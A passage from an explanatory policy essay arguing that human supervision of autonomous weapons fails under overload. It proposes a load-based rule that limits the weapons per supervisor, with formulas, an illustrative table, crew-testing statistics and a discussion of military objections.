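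But everything Heller says about human weakness also applies to the supervisor who is supposed to catch the machine's errors, so his argument supports the claim that overloaded supervision fails. It is a reason to consider using machines without relying on supervisors, and officials contradict themselves if they use it while presenting the supervisor as the safeguard.

It also doesn't show that machines judge better. Nobody seems to have compared humans and machines on the same real targets under the same conditions. A frightened gunner may fire at one car, but a fault in shared software can make every weapon that runs it misclassify the same kind of car.

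### What a load-based rule would have to specify

A rule that limited the supervisor's load would have to count decisions and the time each one takes. Capping the number of weapons wouldn't be enough, because 12 missiles that occasionally need a new target may be less work than three drones over a town.

Suppose λ is the number of decisions each weapon needs per hour, t is the minutes a proper check takes, and W is the minutes between a weapon choosing its target and the last moment to stop it. A supervisor who should be busy no more than 70% of the time has 42 minutes an hour for checks, so the number of weapons n must satisfy

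n ≤ 42 / (λ × t)

This covers only the average hour. If every weapon might choose a target at the same moment, the supervisor must also be able to finish all the checks in time:

n ≤ W / t

The limit is the lower of the two results, rounded down. The table's figures are illustrative and assume three decisions per weapon per hour.

| Time for a check | Time to stop the attack | Limit from average load | Limit if all choose at once | Weapons allowed |
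|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 minute | 1.5 minutes | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The middle row matches the earlier example of the two munitions and the bus. Under this rule, the supervisor would have had only one munition. If the weapons held fire until somebody answered, the average load would set the limit in every row.

The formula assumes that the supervisor checks every engagement. A supervisor on the loop may check only those that seem odd, which makes λ look small and the permitted number of weapons look large. The rule would therefore have to require a check of each engagement or count the unchecked ones as unsupervised.

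A workable rule would need several other parts:

- **Time at the screen.** It could cap each turn at 20 to 30 minutes, with an overlap so that the next person can learn the situation, and limit consecutive night shifts.
- **What happens above the limit.** The weapon could pass decisions to another operator, hold fire, or break off its attack. The launcher that shot down flight 752 did none of these when no answer came.
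- **A test of the crew.** Examiners would plant errors in a simulator and record how many the crew stopped in time.
- **Records.** Each unit would log the weapons per person, the time spent on each decision, and every time somebody overrode the machine.

Testing a crew is difficult because it takes many engagements. To show with 95% confidence that a crew misses fewer than 10% of errors, examiners would need to see it catch 29 in a row. That takes about 1,450 engagements if they plant errors in 2% of them, and 29,000 if they plant one error per 1,000. To finish the test, they would have to plant errors more often, and then assume that the crew does worse in service, where errors are rarer.

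Such a rule wouldn't have to wait for a treaty. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in an event notice published by the UN disarmament office UNODA, notes that when armed forces buy weapons, they specify how people and machines will interact. A ministry could write the check time and the crew test into the contract. A legal argument also supports a minimum time to decide. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) contends that a force which deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets can't use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

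### Military objections

Missile defence is the obvious military objection to these limits. If 20 missiles approach a ship, it could be sunk because of a limit of three weapons or a pause for checking. Under the US directive, supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against such attacks are already exempt from a special review by senior officials. Sharkey also treated automatic defences against incoming missiles as a separate case, but his conditions included constant, vigilant monitoring by a person. People can't do that for hours at a time, so an exception would have to rest on other protections, such as closing the airspace to airliners or switching to automatic mode only once an attack has begun. The need for missile defence doesn't justify exempting munitions that can circle for 20 minutes.

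Commanders would also worry that an enemy who knew the load above which a battery holds fire could send enough cheap decoys to exceed it. Keeping this limit secret would reduce the danger, but then other states couldn't check whether forces were following the rule. They would have trouble checking anyway, because the logs would belong to the force under inspection.

Supervision is also hard to staff. A post where two supervisors take turns at the screen would need at least nine people to cover it around the clock, and for years the US Air Force couldn't fill its existing drone crews. A force that is short of staff might therefore follow the rule only on paper, but the shortage doesn't make an overloaded supervisor any more effective.

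The most serious objection is that a limit could lead commanders to remove human supervisors altogether. If a supervised weapon needs nine trained soldiers and an unsupervised one needs none, commanders have a reason to avoid a rule that applies only to supervised weapons by removing the supervisor. The rule would have to put tighter limits on unsupervised weapons, for example on where they can operate and what they can attack. Governments would then have to agree on when such weapons are acceptable at all, which they have failed to do for more than a decade.
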